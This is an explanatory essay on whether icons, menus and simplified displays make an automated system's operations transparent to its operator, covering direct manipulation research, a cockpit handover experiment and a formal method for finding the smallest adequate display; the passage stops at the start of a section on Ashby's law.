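# Can a symbolic user interface make a system's operations transparent to its operator?

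## What does it mean for an interface to make a system transparent?

A user interface is the part of a machine that a person reads and acts on, such as the dials and switches of a control room or the screen of a phone. Most interfaces are at least partly symbolic. The person reads icons, menus, labels, diagrams or words that stand for what the machine is doing, such as turning a pump or spinning a disk, and gives commands through symbols too. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) says that such an interface gives people feedback that helps them follow what is going on and lets them enter commands. Since at least the early 1980s, designers have also claimed that a good interface makes the machine transparent.

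The operator is whoever controls or supervises the system through the interface and has to step in when it goes wrong. A refinery controller or an airline pilot is an operator in the full sense, while someone typing a letter on a laptop is one only in a weak sense. *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) noted that the operator's work was already shifting from manual control to monitoring automatic systems in order to detect, diagnose and compensate for their failures. A person who rarely touches the machine learns about it mostly from the display, so their ability to detect and diagnose a failure depends heavily on what the display shows.

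An operator's mental model is their own idea of how the system works. Rouse and Morris define it as what lets a person describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states. They were a bit uneasy about the term, because a definition that wide comes close to "whatever the person knows". Still, there is some evidence that people can hold different models of the same system and that the difference matters. In an experiment by Kessel and Wickens (1982), which Rouse and Morris recount, some people trained by controlling a system by hand and others by monitoring automatic control. When both groups then had to monitor, those who had trained by hand did clearly better, even though they could no longer feel the control stick. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two groups had formed different mental models and so relied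 on different cues. This evidence is indirect, because nobody observed the models themselves, but it suggests that what people learn from a display depends partly on what they already know about the machine.

A mental model is fairly stable, whereas situation awareness changes from minute to minute. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who defined it this way, named the three parts perception, comprehension and projection. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) applies her definition to people who oversee AI systems. A driver on a motorway, for example, perceives brake lights, comprehends that a queue has formed, and projects that the van behind her will arrive too fast. Endsley found 47 studies, in the military and elsewhere, in which situation awareness predicted how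 well people performed. A display could support all three parts, or it could support only perception and leave the operator to work out the rest.

### Seeing through and seeing into

Van de Merwe and colleagues find that research on automation commonly uses "transparent" in two opposite senses. With seeing-through transparency, the user doesn't notice the interface or the automation and attends only to the task. The standard example is a remotely operated robot. If the delay is short and the feedback good, the operator handles the remote object as if there were no machine in between. With seeing-into transparency, the operator is meant to notice the machine and can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

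Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, trace the two meanings to two debates that have had little contact. Philosophers of mind and technology ask how users stop noticing a tool, while people who work on the ethics of AI ask how a system arrives at its decisions. Andrada and colleagues see a tension between the two kinds of transparency, since the first needs the user's attention to be elsewhere and the second needs it on the system. They also quote the philosopher Michael Wheeler, who points out that either kind can exist without the other. A technician may fully understand a broken device that nobody could use without noticing it. A device may also work so smoothly that its user forgets about it, even though its inner workings are impenetrable.

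In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US nuclear industry, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) call the two meanings antithetical and prefer an older word, "apparency", for seeing into a system. The ambiguity matters because a designer who sets out to build a "transparent" system could reasonably do either of two incompatible things. Skraaning and colleagues accept automation that runs unnoticed if it is fail-safe, since it frees the operator's attention for other work. They see a problem when such automation can fail dangerously, and they read the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a case of automation that its developers had deliberately designed to go unnoticed.

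### How the word changed sides

Ben Shneiderman's *Direct Manipulation* (1983) is an early and very clear statement of the seeing-through ideal for ordinary computers. Direct manipulation was his name for interfaces in which the user acts on visible representations of objects and sees the result at once, whereas older systems made people type commands from memory. The article opens by claiming that "the computer becomes transparent" and leaves users free to concentrate on their tasks. His favorite example is driving, where you turn the wheel left, see the view through the windshield shift, and correct. He asks the reader to imagine typing one command to turn left 30 degrees and another to find out where the car is, which he thought was about the level of many office computers of the time. He also cites Rutkowski's principle of transparency, under which "the tool itself seems to disappear".

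This is mostly a claim about attention. Shneiderman also expected users to comprehend the system and predict its responses, which sounds closer to seeing into it, but he seems to have meant the responses of objects on the screen, such as a paragraph moving or a column adding up. The claim doesn't require users to know what the computer does to produce them.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought that the word "transparent" had reversed its meaning. In "Seeing through Computers", a 1997 essay in The American Prospect, she recalls that around 1980 most users who called a computer transparent meant that they could open the hood and poke around, whereas Macintosh users meant that attractive, readable icons let them get things done without going below the surface of the screen. Turkle calls the new graphical interfaces opaque, and her book *Life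 On The Screen* describes the Macintosh as encouraging people to work "in ignorance of the underlying mechanism". In her memoir, *The Empathy Diaries*, she remembers colleagues gathering to stare at the first Macintosh to reach MIT, which had icons for folders, documents and a trash can, and nothing to suggest what lay underneath. Apple called the interface transparent, but she writes that "this transparency was what we used to mean when we said 'opacity.'" A reader copied this passage from the memoir into a forum thread titled *Turkle, empathy, Steve Jobs and the Macintosh*.

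Turkle is right about the word, but it is less clear how much most users lost. The older transparency was mainly available to people who could program, and a typed command to delete a file showed no more of the disk than a picture of a trash can does. A story in her own essay also makes it harder to simply prefer the open machine. In 1990 the Computer Museum in Boston opened a giant walk-through computer, built so that visitors could follow a single keyboard command from a route-finding program down through layers of software and hardware to the electrons on a chip. The museum studied its visitors and found that many had not realized there were layers at all. The next version of the exhibit explained what a disk drive does and dropped the algorithm. Turkle tells this as a story of loss, and it probably was one, but many visitors to the first exhibit did not learn how the machine worked even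 with its inside in full view.

Asking what the user stops noticing resolves some of the dispute. One of Shneiderman's examples is a control system for refineries, paper mills and power plants. The manager sees a colored diagram of the plant, with red lines wherever a sensor reading is outside its normal range. Pressing a button brings up the troublesome component, and pressing again shows its individual sensors. If this works, the computer that draws the diagram is transparent in the sense that the manager stops noticing it, and the plant is transparent in the sense that the manager can see what is happening inside it. An operator needs roughly this combination.

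Operators have to read a diagram, though; they don't see the system directly through it. Susser's *Transparent Media and the Development of Digital Habits* uses the philosopher Don Ihde's distinction between eyeglasses, which people look through, and instruments such as thermometers, which people have to read. With practice, you can glance at a thermometer and immediately know that it is cold. But you are still reading a number, and Susser adds the condition that the number has to be accurate. A thermometer stuck at 18 degrees looks just like a working one, whereas people notice when their glasses are dirty because the view is blurred.

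### A file in the trash

The trash can on a computer desktop is a small example of the same problem. When a user drags a file onto the icon, the file disappears from its folder, and on many systems the can now looks full. The user can correctly conclude that the file is out of the folder and that they can get it back by opening the can and dragging it out.

Below the screen, very little has happened. The system has changed where it lists the file, and the data usually sits where it sat before and takes up just as much space. Even when the user empties the trash, the system typically removes the listing and marks the space as free for reuse. The data usually stays on the disk until something else overwrites it, which could take minutes or years, and in the meantime recovery software can often read it. (Many solid-state drives clear the freed space sooner, and encryption changes the picture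 again. The icon looks the same in every case.)

Someone tidying a folder doesn't need these details, and the designer was right to leave them out, but they matter a great deal to someone about to sell a laptop after deleting ten years of tax returns from it. The metaphor makes things worse, because paper thrown in a real trash can is gone once the truck has collected it. Shneiderman warned in 1983 that users may grasp an analogy quickly and then draw false conclusions from it about what the system allows. Susser argues more broadly that digital media conceal the effects our actions have inside the machine, such as the traces left by clicks and key presses, so people never get the feedback that would teach them better habits.

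### Accurate, sufficient, understood

In the trash can example, nothing on the screen was false, but the seller of the laptop still formed a false belief. So it helps to separate three conditions a display has to meet. The field has no standard names for them, so the labels here are only for convenience. A display is accurate if its symbols match the state of the machine. It is sufficient if it shows every difference in machine state that matters to the operator's task. It is understood if the operator notices it and interprets it correctly in the time available.

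A fuel gauge stuck at half while the tank runs dry is inaccurate. An oven light that shows only that the heat is on is accurate but insufficient for a baker who needs to know whether the oven has reached 200 degrees. The crossed-out square with a circle inside on a sweater's label is accurate and sufficient, but it doesn't inform a buyer who has never learned that it means "do not tumble dry".

An engineer can check accuracy without an operator, by comparing the display with the machine. Sufficiency also depends on the task, so the same trash can is good enough for the person tidying up but not for the person selling the laptop. It depends on whose task it is, too. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish the operator, who needs to understand and predict the automation, from the regulator, who needs to trace how a failure happened. Andrada and colleagues extend seeing-into further, to an AI system's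 training data, its energy use and the labor behind it. A citizen may fairly ask about these, but they are of little use to an operator in the middle of a shift.

Whether an operator understands a display depends on their mental model and how much time they have. Shneiderman granted that an icon may take as much learning as a word, and that icons in airports serving speakers of many languages are not always obvious. Making a display understandable can also conflict with making it sufficient, because the easy way to make it sufficient is to add more information. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that extra information may require more mental effort from the operator, although it may also save the effort of working out what the machine is doing. Which effect is larger probably depends on the design.

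In the late 1980s, Earl Wiener of the University of Miami spent three years studying crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then an unusually automated aircraft. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reports that the pilots were generally enthusiastic about flying it but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. A lecture slide titled *Wiener (1989)* lists the questions that came out of his observations: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? According to the slide, pilots construct the answers from their mental models of how things work. Seeing-into transparency is meant to answer almost exactly these questions. If all three conditions held, an operator could answer them by looking at the display, early enough to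 step in if the system is doing something wrong or is about to.

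## How do icons and menus show what a machine is doing, and does it help?

In April 1981 Xerox announced the 8010 Star, an office computer. It was the first commercial product that people operated mainly by pointing at pictures of things on a screen. Five of its designers explained their thinking in Byte magazine (1982). They had worked for two years before writing any of the product's software, because they wanted to decide first how users should think of the machine.

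The Star's designers decided that users should think of it as an office. The screen looked like a desktop, with small pictures of documents, folders, file drawers, a printer, an in-basket and an out-basket. There was no command for sending mail; the user moved a document to the out-basket. When new mail came, an envelope appeared in the in-basket. "Property sheets" gave details that the pictures couldn't show. If a user selected a word and pressed a key, a form appeared with properties such as typeface and size. The current settings were shown in reversed colors. The system had a couple of hundred properties, so each form showed only those that applied to the selected object. When the machine was in a mode, a message appeared at the top of the screen and the cursor changed shape.

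The designers thought that once everything relevant is visible, "the display becomes reality". Users can then understand objects by how they look and commands by what changes on the screen, and they can run small experiments to check their understanding. For a page of text this came close to being true, since the page on the screen was very nearly the page that came out of the printer. (The screen had only 72 dots per inch, which was too coarse for an exact match.)

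The printer icon showed less clearly what would happen to a document moved onto it. Moving a document to the out-basket or a file drawer took it off the desktop, so for consistency printing should have done the same. But the nearest thing in a real office was the copier, and nobody expects a copier to destroy the original. The designers never reached a consensus. They eventually had the system put the document back where it came from, partly because a user who had just got a letter right would be angry to see it vanish. That was probably the right choice, but new users could only guess from the icon what the printer was for, and had to try it to learn how it behaved.

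### The two gulfs

The Star's designers had a list of principles but no real theory of why they worked. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) tried to supply one for this whole style of interface in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*. They describe two gulfs between a user's goals and a machine's states. The gulf of execution lies between what the user wants and the commands the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the machine displays and what the user needs to know to tell whether the command worked. Crossing either gulf takes mental effort, and the less effort it takes, the more direct the interface feels.

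A user takes two steps to act through an interface and two more to interpret the result. Suppose someone wants the water in a tank to rise at a certain rate. She first has to translate that goal into something the interface can express, such as opening a valve further, and then into a physical action, such as dragging a slider. When the display changes, she has to work out what the change means, and then whether it is what she wanted. Semantic distance is the gap between what the user has in mind and the meanings the interface offers. Articulatory distance is the gap between a meaning and its physical form, which may be a word, a shape or a movement of the hand.

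If the only gauge on the tank shows the current water level, the operator has to read it several times and work out the rate in her head. The level gauge is accurate and gives her enough information to do this, but she may not have time. A gauge that shows the rate itself removes this work and so shortens the semantic distance. Articulatory distance depends on the form of the display. A moving graph and a column of numbers can carry the same information, but only the graph shows a rise as a line going up.

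Distance also depends on the task. A piano is more direct than a violin for playing a single middle C, since you just press its key. The violin is more direct for adding vibrato to the note, because a piano's mechanism throws a hammer at the string and the player never touches the string.

The feeling of handling things directly requires more than short distances. Hutchins and colleagues contrast two metaphors for an interface. In the conversation metaphor, user and computer exchange statements about a world that the interface doesn't show. In the model-world metaphor, the interface is a small world in which the user acts. The main technical requirement for a model world is that the user can use the machine's output as part of the next input. On most computers of the time, a command to list files produced a list of names, and changing a name on the screen didn't affect the file. If the user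 can instead point at an item in the list and open, move or delete it, the list in effect puts the files in front of her. Words on a screen can work this way as well as pictures can, but the interface must respond quickly and not draw attention to itself.

When all this works together, users feel that they are touching the objects themselves, which is the seeing-through kind of transparency. Hutchins and colleagues acknowledge that this feeling is an illusion the designer has to maintain, and they compare the user to a theatergoer who willingly forgets that the characters are actors.

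How much this matters depends on what the pictures stand for. Johnson and Roberts (1989), in *Direct manipulation*, a short companion piece to a retrospective on the Star, point out that in a drawing program the circle on the screen is the thing the user wants to change. In file management, databases, and command and control, the screen only represents the information that matters, so there is always at least one level of indirection. A refinery controller can drag a picture of a valve as smoothly as an illustrator drags a circle, but the picture only represents the actual valve in the plant.

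### Hidden operations

Hutchins and colleagues open with an example of how direct manipulation could be used for statistics. An icon stands for a table of numbers. To plot one column against another, the user copies a graph icon and draws lines from the columns to its axes. To plot logarithms, she puts a function icon in between. To run an analysis of variance (a standard test of whether the averages of several groups differ), she connects the data to an icon for that test. If the plot shows two separate clusters, she can circle each one and treat the circled points as a new table. Hutchins and colleagues write that such a system has "no hidden operations" and that what you see is what you get.

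This is true only of the connections between icons. Anyone who looks at the screen can see which data went where and in what order, but not what happened inside each icon. An analysis of variance is a series of calculations that rests on assumptions about the data, for instance that the groups are about equally spread out. One program might drop every row with a missing value and another might fill the gaps with averages, and both could use the same icon. Hutchins and colleagues say that the user needs expertise in the task, and a good statistician would know to ask about missing values, but she would have to look for the answer outside the diagram. Being able to connect an analysis of variance is of no use to someone who doesn't know what one is. Hutchins and colleagues concede this too, saying that if the interface really is invisible, the user faces the full difficulty of the task.

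The circled cluster shows a limit that Hutchins and colleagues discuss in their closing section. Direct manipulation has trouble with variables and with distinguishing one element from a whole set or class. When the user circles a cluster, she could mean those forty points or every point with a reading above 10. These look identical on today's data but may differ on next month's, and a typed rule would make clear which she meant, while the circle doesn't. Hutchins and colleagues add that a user with a repetitive job is probably better off writing a script, that pointing makes the user responsible for precision, and that they knew of no really useful direct manipulation environment for programming. The Star's designers had recognized the same limit. Their guidelines listed "concrete", "visible" and "editing" as easy and "abstract", "invisible" and "programming" as hard, and the designers tried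 to keep everything hard out of the user's way.

In *HCI and the Inadequacies of Direct Manipulation Systems* (1993), the interface designer Bill Buxton complained that the Macintosh style had become a standard to reach when it should have been a starting point. His example was scope, or which things a command applies to. The Macintosh trash can shows how scope can be unclear. To avoid confusing users with several cans, the system gathered the discarded files from every disk under one icon. According to Siencnik's notes on a critique of the desktop metaphor, a user who emptied the trash to make room on a floppy disk also deleted the discarded files from the other disk. The icon correctly showed that the trash contained something, but not which disk the files were on.

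A picture of a system's current state has no obvious place for a rule about cases that haven't come up yet, such as "if the pressure passes a certain value, the pump will stop." This is a serious gap for an operator supervising an automatic system, who wants to know what it will do next, because the answer is often a rule of this kind. A designer can add the rule in words or symbols, but then the operator is reading a description again.

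Designers also can't rely on users to say whether the gulfs have closed. Hutchins and colleagues describe an expert in vi, a text editor controlled by typing letters. When he thought of deleting a word, his fingers typed "dw", and he asked how anything could be more direct. Hutchins and colleagues answer that practice has made crossing the gulf automatic without narrowing it, and that such users credit the system with work they have done themselves. So an interface can feel transparent either because it fits the task or because the user has practiced for a few hundred hours. The difference probably shows in unusual situations, since habits cover only what people have practiced. Those are also the situations in which an operator most needs to step in.

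### Do people do better with icons?

The Star's designers had learned not to trust their own sense of what would be easy. They built six schemes for the mouse buttons, all of which had seemed workable, but new users found none of them completely easy. The designers then combined the best parts of two schemes into a seventh, which users did find completely easy. If experienced designers could misjudge two or three buttons, claims about whole styles of interface needed testing too.

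Early tests didn't settle whether icons and menus help. In *User performance with command, menu, and iconic interfaces* (1985), Whiteside, Jones, Levy and Wixon measured how well 76 people with varying computer experience used seven systems. Some systems were much more usable than others, but performance and preference were related to how carefully a system was designed, not to whether it used commands, menus or icons. People had trouble with feedback, help and navigation in all three styles.

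Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez (1992), in *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits*, summarize the same study more harshly, saying that the iconic interfaces were worse than menus and commands for new users and for people transferring from another system. Both accounts could be right. The study spread seven systems over three styles, so one or two clumsy products could have lowered the icons' results, which would then be weak evidence about icons in general.

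Wixon, one of the experimenters, came to doubt that the styles were the right thing to compare. In *Interface Style and Eclecticism*, Wixon and Good (1987) pointed out that a menu becomes something like a command language once practiced users type their choices before the menu appears. Direct manipulation is meant to keep the objects of interest in view, yet users have to pull down menus and scroll through files to find them. They preferred to ask how transparent a system is to a particular user doing a particular job, and how well it helps the user recover when something breaks down. They thought well-designed direct manipulation systems often did well on both counts, for example by offering an undo command. But they warned that if a system does far more than its users need, making everything visible may only make the clutter more obvious.

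Other results from the same years favor direct manipulation more clearly. In *Evaluating User Interface Complexity*, a 1987 conference paper, John Karat found that users performed much better with direct manipulation than with a command language. According to Ballas and colleagues, his users were consistently faster at several file-management jobs when they could point at icons and drag them, though the command language was better for one type of job. Karat's formal models of what a user needs to know for each system did not accurately predict the advantage. He thought this was because the models took too little account of errors. That fits a remark by Hutchins and colleagues that you can easily type the name of an object that doesn't exist, but you can't point at one.

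In tasks closer to an operator's work, the results again varied with the task. Ballas and colleagues cite a simulated parts-manufacturing system where direct manipulation improved results on three of five measures, such as cost and late deliveries. They also cite a study of emergency displays for fighter aircraft, in which a plain checklist of the steps improved performance but a cockpit diagram showing which controls to use did not.

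### Taking over from the computer

In most of these studies the user was in control throughout, but Ballas and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory studied what happens when a user takes back a task that a computer has been doing for a while. Twenty people from the laboratory, two of them licensed pilots, did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a gunsight on a moving enemy aircraft, and on another part of the screen they judged whether approaching fighters, airplanes and missile sites were hostile.

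A simulated onboard computer helped with these judgments by coloring the targets. Red meant hostile and blue meant neutral, and the person only had to confirm the color. Amber meant the computer couldn't classify the target, so the person had to do it from the target's behavior. For example, a fighter on a constant bearing was hostile, and one that was bearing away was neutral. When tracking became difficult, the computer took over the judgments completely, and it returned them to the person when tracking became easier.

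The experiment varied two features from the theory, semantic distance and engagement. People saw either a simulated radar picture with moving symbols (low semantic distance) or a table of the relevant numbers (high semantic distance). They either touched the target on the screen (direct engagement) or typed its number on a keypad (indirect engagement). Five people used each of the four resulting interfaces. Ballas and colleagues compared each person's response time on the first decision after the handover with their time on the seventh, about a minute later. They called the extra time on the first decision the "automation deficit".

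| Interface | Display | Input | First decision after handover | Seventh decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct manipulation | radar picture | touchscreen | fast | equally fast |
| Hybrid | radar picture | keypad | slow | faster |
| Hybrid | table | touchscreen | slow | faster |
| Command language | table | keypad | slow | still slow |

People with the full direct manipulation interface showed virtually no deficit. The largest deficits were in the two hybrids, where people started slowly and then sped up. People with the command interface sped up little and were still slow at the seventh decision. Averaged over all responses, however, the four interfaces did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy, because people with the hybrid and command interfaces caught up when targets arrived less often.

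The evidence is thin. Only five people used each interface, and each person used only one, so a couple of naturally quick people in one group could account for much of a difference between interfaces. The strongest statistical result (F(3,8) = 11.9, p < .002) comes from the 12 people whom Ballas and colleagues retested four months later, about three per interface. They found a similar pattern in the original 20, which is somewhat reassuring, but the retest is not an independent replication because those 12 were among the 20.

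The picture may have helped partly because people followed the situation while the computer was in charge. Those with the radar picture noticed that activity picked up just before each handover, and they said they could often see the handover coming. Those with the table mostly did not notice, although the same events happened at the same times. This looks like a fairly coarse gain in situation awareness, since people could recall roughly how many targets there had been but not the details. Ballas and colleagues also left the targets' positions out of the table because the task didn't require them. The picture therefore had more information as well as a better form, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these helped.

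The picture wasn't better for every decision, either. The deficit was larger with the table when people had to classify an amber target, but larger with the picture when they only had to confirm a color, probably because confirming takes a single value, which is easy to find in a table. Accuracy was 95 percent for confirming and 78 percent for classifying. It was lowest where people had to watch whether a number was changing, as with a fighter's bearing, which is the same problem as with the water tank. Ballas and colleagues concluded that the theory needs to allow for different representations for different decisions, which is hard to reconcile with one faithful model world.

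The touchscreen also had a drawback. In the first seconds after a handover, people who used it were worse at keeping the gunsight on the enemy aircraft than people who used the keypad. Pointing with a finger is itself a kind of tracking, and it seems to have interfered with using the joystick. Most operators have several tasks, and an interface that makes one more direct can evidently make another harder.

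David Kieras and David Meyer at the University of Michigan later built computer simulations of a person doing this task, including the eye movements. In his final report on the project, *Computational Modeling of Multimodal I/O in Simulated Cockpits* (2001), Kieras puts the deficit at 1.3 seconds for a version with the radar picture and a keypad. He attributes it to the person having to catch up. While the computer is in control, the person looks at the tracking task and ignores the other display. After the handover, several targets may be waiting, and the person has to search for one to start with and may well pick the wrong one. On this account, the delay comes mostly from where people look, and less from how well they understand the system.

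Kieras and Meyer worked with Ballas again to compare two of the original interfaces. In *Towards demystification of direct manipulation* (2001), they argue that so many psychological mechanisms interact in direct manipulation that intuition is a poor guide to how a given interface will perform. They instead simulated two users, one who uses the fastest possible strategy and one who does the job in a plain, unhurried way, and expected real people to fall between them.

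One test supported the catching-up explanation, and another gave a more mixed result. If that explanation is right, there should be no deficit when hardly anything is waiting at the handover. Ballas's group ran that version of the task and found none, as the simulations had predicted before anyone looked at the data. The group also tried playing a sound from the direction of the target that needed attention first. If people had used the sound to choose their first target, the deficit should have shrunk drastically. Instead, the group found a small improvement across all the decisions, which Kieras could account for by assuming that the sound simply drew people's eyes.

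The computer in this task always answered correctly while it was in charge, and it handed over because the other job had become easier. An operator who takes over after the automation fails will often find a lot of work waiting, and Ballas and colleagues found that the interface mattered most in that condition. Some of the computer's earlier decisions may also be wrong, and participants in this experiment never had to look for such errors.

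## When does a simplified display tell the operator enough?

Experiments like the one at the Naval Research Laboratory can show which existing display people handle better, but they are a slow way to find out whether a display leaves out something the operator will eventually need. An engineer can check part of this without participants by comparing the display with a description of the machine.

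Every display leaves out some details of the machine's behavior. Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, and Asaf Degani of NASA's Ames Research Center found that designers mostly decided by intuition what to leave out. They wanted a method that would give the smallest display an operator can safely rely on. In their 2002 NASA report, *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, they note that a designer could guarantee enough information by giving the user every detail, but the manual would be huge and nobody could keep track of it all.

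### A condition for prediction

Suppose a machine is always in exactly one state, s, out of a fixed list. The state includes everything that affects what the machine will do next, including settings that nobody can see. The display turns each state into a symbol, f(s). For the baker's oven light, f(s) is "on" in every state where the heat is on, whatever the temperature. Let a be a command from the operator or an event that the operator can observe, such as a timer going off, and let next(s, a) be the state that follows if a happens in state s. The display supports prediction if this holds for every pair of states s and t and every a that can happen in both:

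if f(s) = f(t), then f(next(s, a)) = f(next(t, a))

The condition requires that any two states that look the same on the display still look the same after *a* happens. When it holds, an operator who sees the current symbol and knows what *a* is can predict the next symbol without knowing which of the two states the machine was in. The new states also share a symbol, so the condition applies to them too, and the operator can predict the symbol displayed after any sequence of commands and events.

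A blank screen passes this test because it looks the same in every state, which makes it perfectly predictable. The task therefore adds a second requirement, that two states may share a symbol only if the difference between them doesn't matter to the operator. The baker's oven light fails this requirement. A display that meets both requirements tells the operator enough, at least if the operator's job is to know what the machine is doing and what it will do next.

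W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), describes a machine with five states in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). It always goes from a to e, from c to a, and from d to b, and it stays put once it reaches b or e. An observer who can't tell a from d, or b from e, loses some detail and sees only three states, but he can still predict which one comes next. Another observer lumps a, b and c together as P, and d and e as Q. He can't predict when P will turn into Q, because that happens only if the machine was in a, and he can't tell a from b or c.

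Ashby gives an example from arithmetic. Someone who knows only the rules for multiplying odd and even numbers, such as even times odd gives even, knows almost nothing about multiplication but can always tell whether a product will be odd or even. Someone who has memorized only 2 × 2, 2 × 4 and 4 × 4 can't answer 4 × 8. Ashby calls the first kind of knowledge "partial and yet complete in itself", which is roughly what a simplified display should give the operator.

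### The HOLD display

Heymann and Degani mention a pilot who can't tell whether a command will put the autopilot into climb mode or level-flight mode. A simple made-up autopilot shows the problem. Its display shows HOLD, CLIMB or DESCEND, and its one button sends the aircraft to its next assigned altitude. The display shows HOLD whenever the aircraft flies level, but the autopilot can then be in either of two internal states, one with the next altitude above the aircraft and one with it below. A message from the ground can switch the autopilot between these states without changing the display. Pressing the button makes the aircraft climb in the first state and descend in the second.

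The display shows HOLD in both states, which is accurate since the aircraft is holding its altitude in each. But the condition fails because the same press changes the display to CLIMB from one state and to DESCEND from the other.

Training can't fix this, because the operator sees the same display in both states. If she expects a climb whenever the display shows HOLD, she is wrong every time the next altitude is below the aircraft. Memory doesn't help either, because the display doesn't change when the system switches between the two states. Training can teach her that the button might do either thing, which is worth knowing, but she still can't predict which. Experience may even make matters worse. If the next altitude is above the aircraft 19 times out of 20, she will probably come to think of the button as the climb button.

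One added symbol does fix it. If the display shows HOLD with an upward arrow when the next altitude is above the aircraft, and plain HOLD when it is below, the two states no longer share a symbol and the condition holds. Now training is useful, because there is a difference on the screen that she can learn to read. (The designer could also change the machine, for example by giving it separate buttons for climbing and descending.)

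A machine can have far more states than its display needs symbols, because two states need different symbols only if they lead to different outcomes. Each independent yes-or-no condition, such as whether a door is locked or a pump is running, doubles the number of possible states, so ten conditions give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. But if the button's effect depends only on whether the next altitude is above or below the aircraft, the 1,024 states fall into two groups of 512, and the operator needs two symbols.

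But this grouping is easy to get wrong by hand, because states that respond the same way now can respond differently later. Suppose the autopilot also ignores the button whenever hydraulic pressure is low. Three symbols are enough to show what the button will do now: one for "the button does nothing", one for "it will climb" and one for "it will descend". When the pressure recovers, however, some of the "does nothing" states become climb states and others become descend states, so an operator who has to predict what the button will do after the recovery needs a fourth symbol.

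The designer could avoid the grouping by putting ten lamps on the panel, one for each condition. The lamps can show all 1,024 combinations, so this display is sufficient. But the operator has to work out from the pattern of lamps what the button will do, possibly in a hurry, and she may well get it wrong.

### Checking a car's transmission

Heymann and Degani's method starts with a description of the machine and a statement of which differences between its states the operator has to follow. They then add the interface and what they call the user model, the account of the machine that the operator gets from the manual and training. The method covers what information the operator gets and when, but not how it looks on the screen.

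An engineer checks an interface by listing every pair of states that the machine and the user model can reach together. In an error state, the machine is in one mode and the user model indicates another. In a blocking state, the machine can make an observable change that the user model doesn't include, so the operator sees something happen that isn't in the manual. In other work, Degani and Heymann also look for augmenting states, in which the user model includes a change that the machine can't make. A manual would create one if it described a button as working during landing when the autopilot doesn't respond to it.

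The main example is a simplified vehicle transmission. The driver pushes a lever up or down to change between LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH speed. Within each speed, the transmission also shifts by itself between internal torque settings. Its eight states are L1, L2 and L3 within LOW, M1 and M2 within MEDIUM, and H1, H2 and H3 within HIGH. The driver doesn't care about the torque settings and only has to know which speed the transmission is in and which it will enter next.

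The obvious display has one symbol for each of the three speeds, and it is nearly good enough. From MEDIUM and from HIGH, the operator can always predict the result of pushing the lever. But pushing it up from LOW leads to MEDIUM if the transmission is in L1 or L2, and to HIGH if it is in L3. This is the HOLD problem again, though it is much harder to notice in this machine.

Heymann and Degani then try a display that splits LOW in two. LOW-1 is supposed to mean that the next push up leads to MEDIUM, and LOW-2 that it leads to HIGH. The display changes from LOW-1 to LOW-2 when it registers an automatic up-shift. The side-by-side check finds an error state after two steps. The transmission starts in L1 and shifts automatically to L2, and the display changes to LOW-2. The driver then pushes the lever up and expects HIGH, but the transmission goes to MEDIUM. A push up leads to HIGH only from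 L3, which takes two automatic shifts to reach, and the display changed after one.

| State of the transmission | A push up leads to | Three-symbol display | Display with LOW split in two | Smallest adequate display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | MEDIUM | LOW | LOW-1 | LOW, setting 1 |
| L2, reached from L1 | MEDIUM | LOW | LOW-2 (wrong) | LOW, setting 2 |
| L3 | HIGH | LOW | LOW-2 | LOW, setting 3 |
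| M1 or M2 | HIGH | MEDIUM | MEDIUM | MEDIUM |
| H1, H2 or H3 | no higher speed | HIGH | HIGH | HIGH |

Instead of guessing and checking, an engineer can use a procedure that Heymann and Degani describe. It checks whether each pair of states may share a symbol. Of the transmission's 28 pairs, it rules out the 21 whose states belong to different speeds. For each of the other seven, it compares where the same event takes the two states. L3 can't share a symbol with L1 or L2, because a push up takes L3 to HIGH and the others to MEDIUM. L1 and L2 can't share one either, because an automatic up-shift takes L1 to L2 and L2 to L3, and the procedure has already ruled out L2 and L3 as a pair. It repeats these checks until it rules out no more pairs, then merges the states that may still share a symbol into the largest groups it can. M1 and M2 may share a symbol, and so may H1, H2 and H3, which gives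 five symbols for the eight states.

How simple a display can be depends on how far ahead the operator has to predict. If the car had a sensor that detected L3 directly, a single warning lamp would be enough for a driver who only wants to know what the lever will do now, since it does the same thing in L1 and L2. But Heymann and Degani want the driver to be able to follow the transmission through any sequence of shifts. L1 and L2 then need separate symbols, because one automatic up-shift followed by a push ends in MEDIUM from L1 and in HIGH from L2.

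Heymann and Degani also apply the procedure to an abstract machine with nine states and 25 transitions, and get a version with five states and 16 transitions. Two of the original states belong to two groups each, so the symbol for such a state can depend on how the machine got there. Groups can overlap because some events can't happen in some states, so states 1 and 2 can each be compatible with state 3 without being compatible with each other. Other machines have several smallest displays, so a designer has to choose among them on other grounds, such as what users prefer.

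Heymann and Degani also admit that the displays the procedure finds are not necessarily intuitive. In the nine-state example they named the groups A to E. The states in a group behave alike, but there may be no ordinary word for what they have in common. "LOW, setting 2" at least refers to something in the gearbox, but a symbol that means "state 2, 3 or 5" would be hard to learn and harder to remember in an emergency. So operators may understand the smallest sufficient display poorly, and a slightly larger one with familiar symbols could easily be the better choice.

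### Does a complex machine need a complex display?

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how simple a display can be. It doesn't require a complex system to have an equally complex interface, though people sometimes cite it to argue this.

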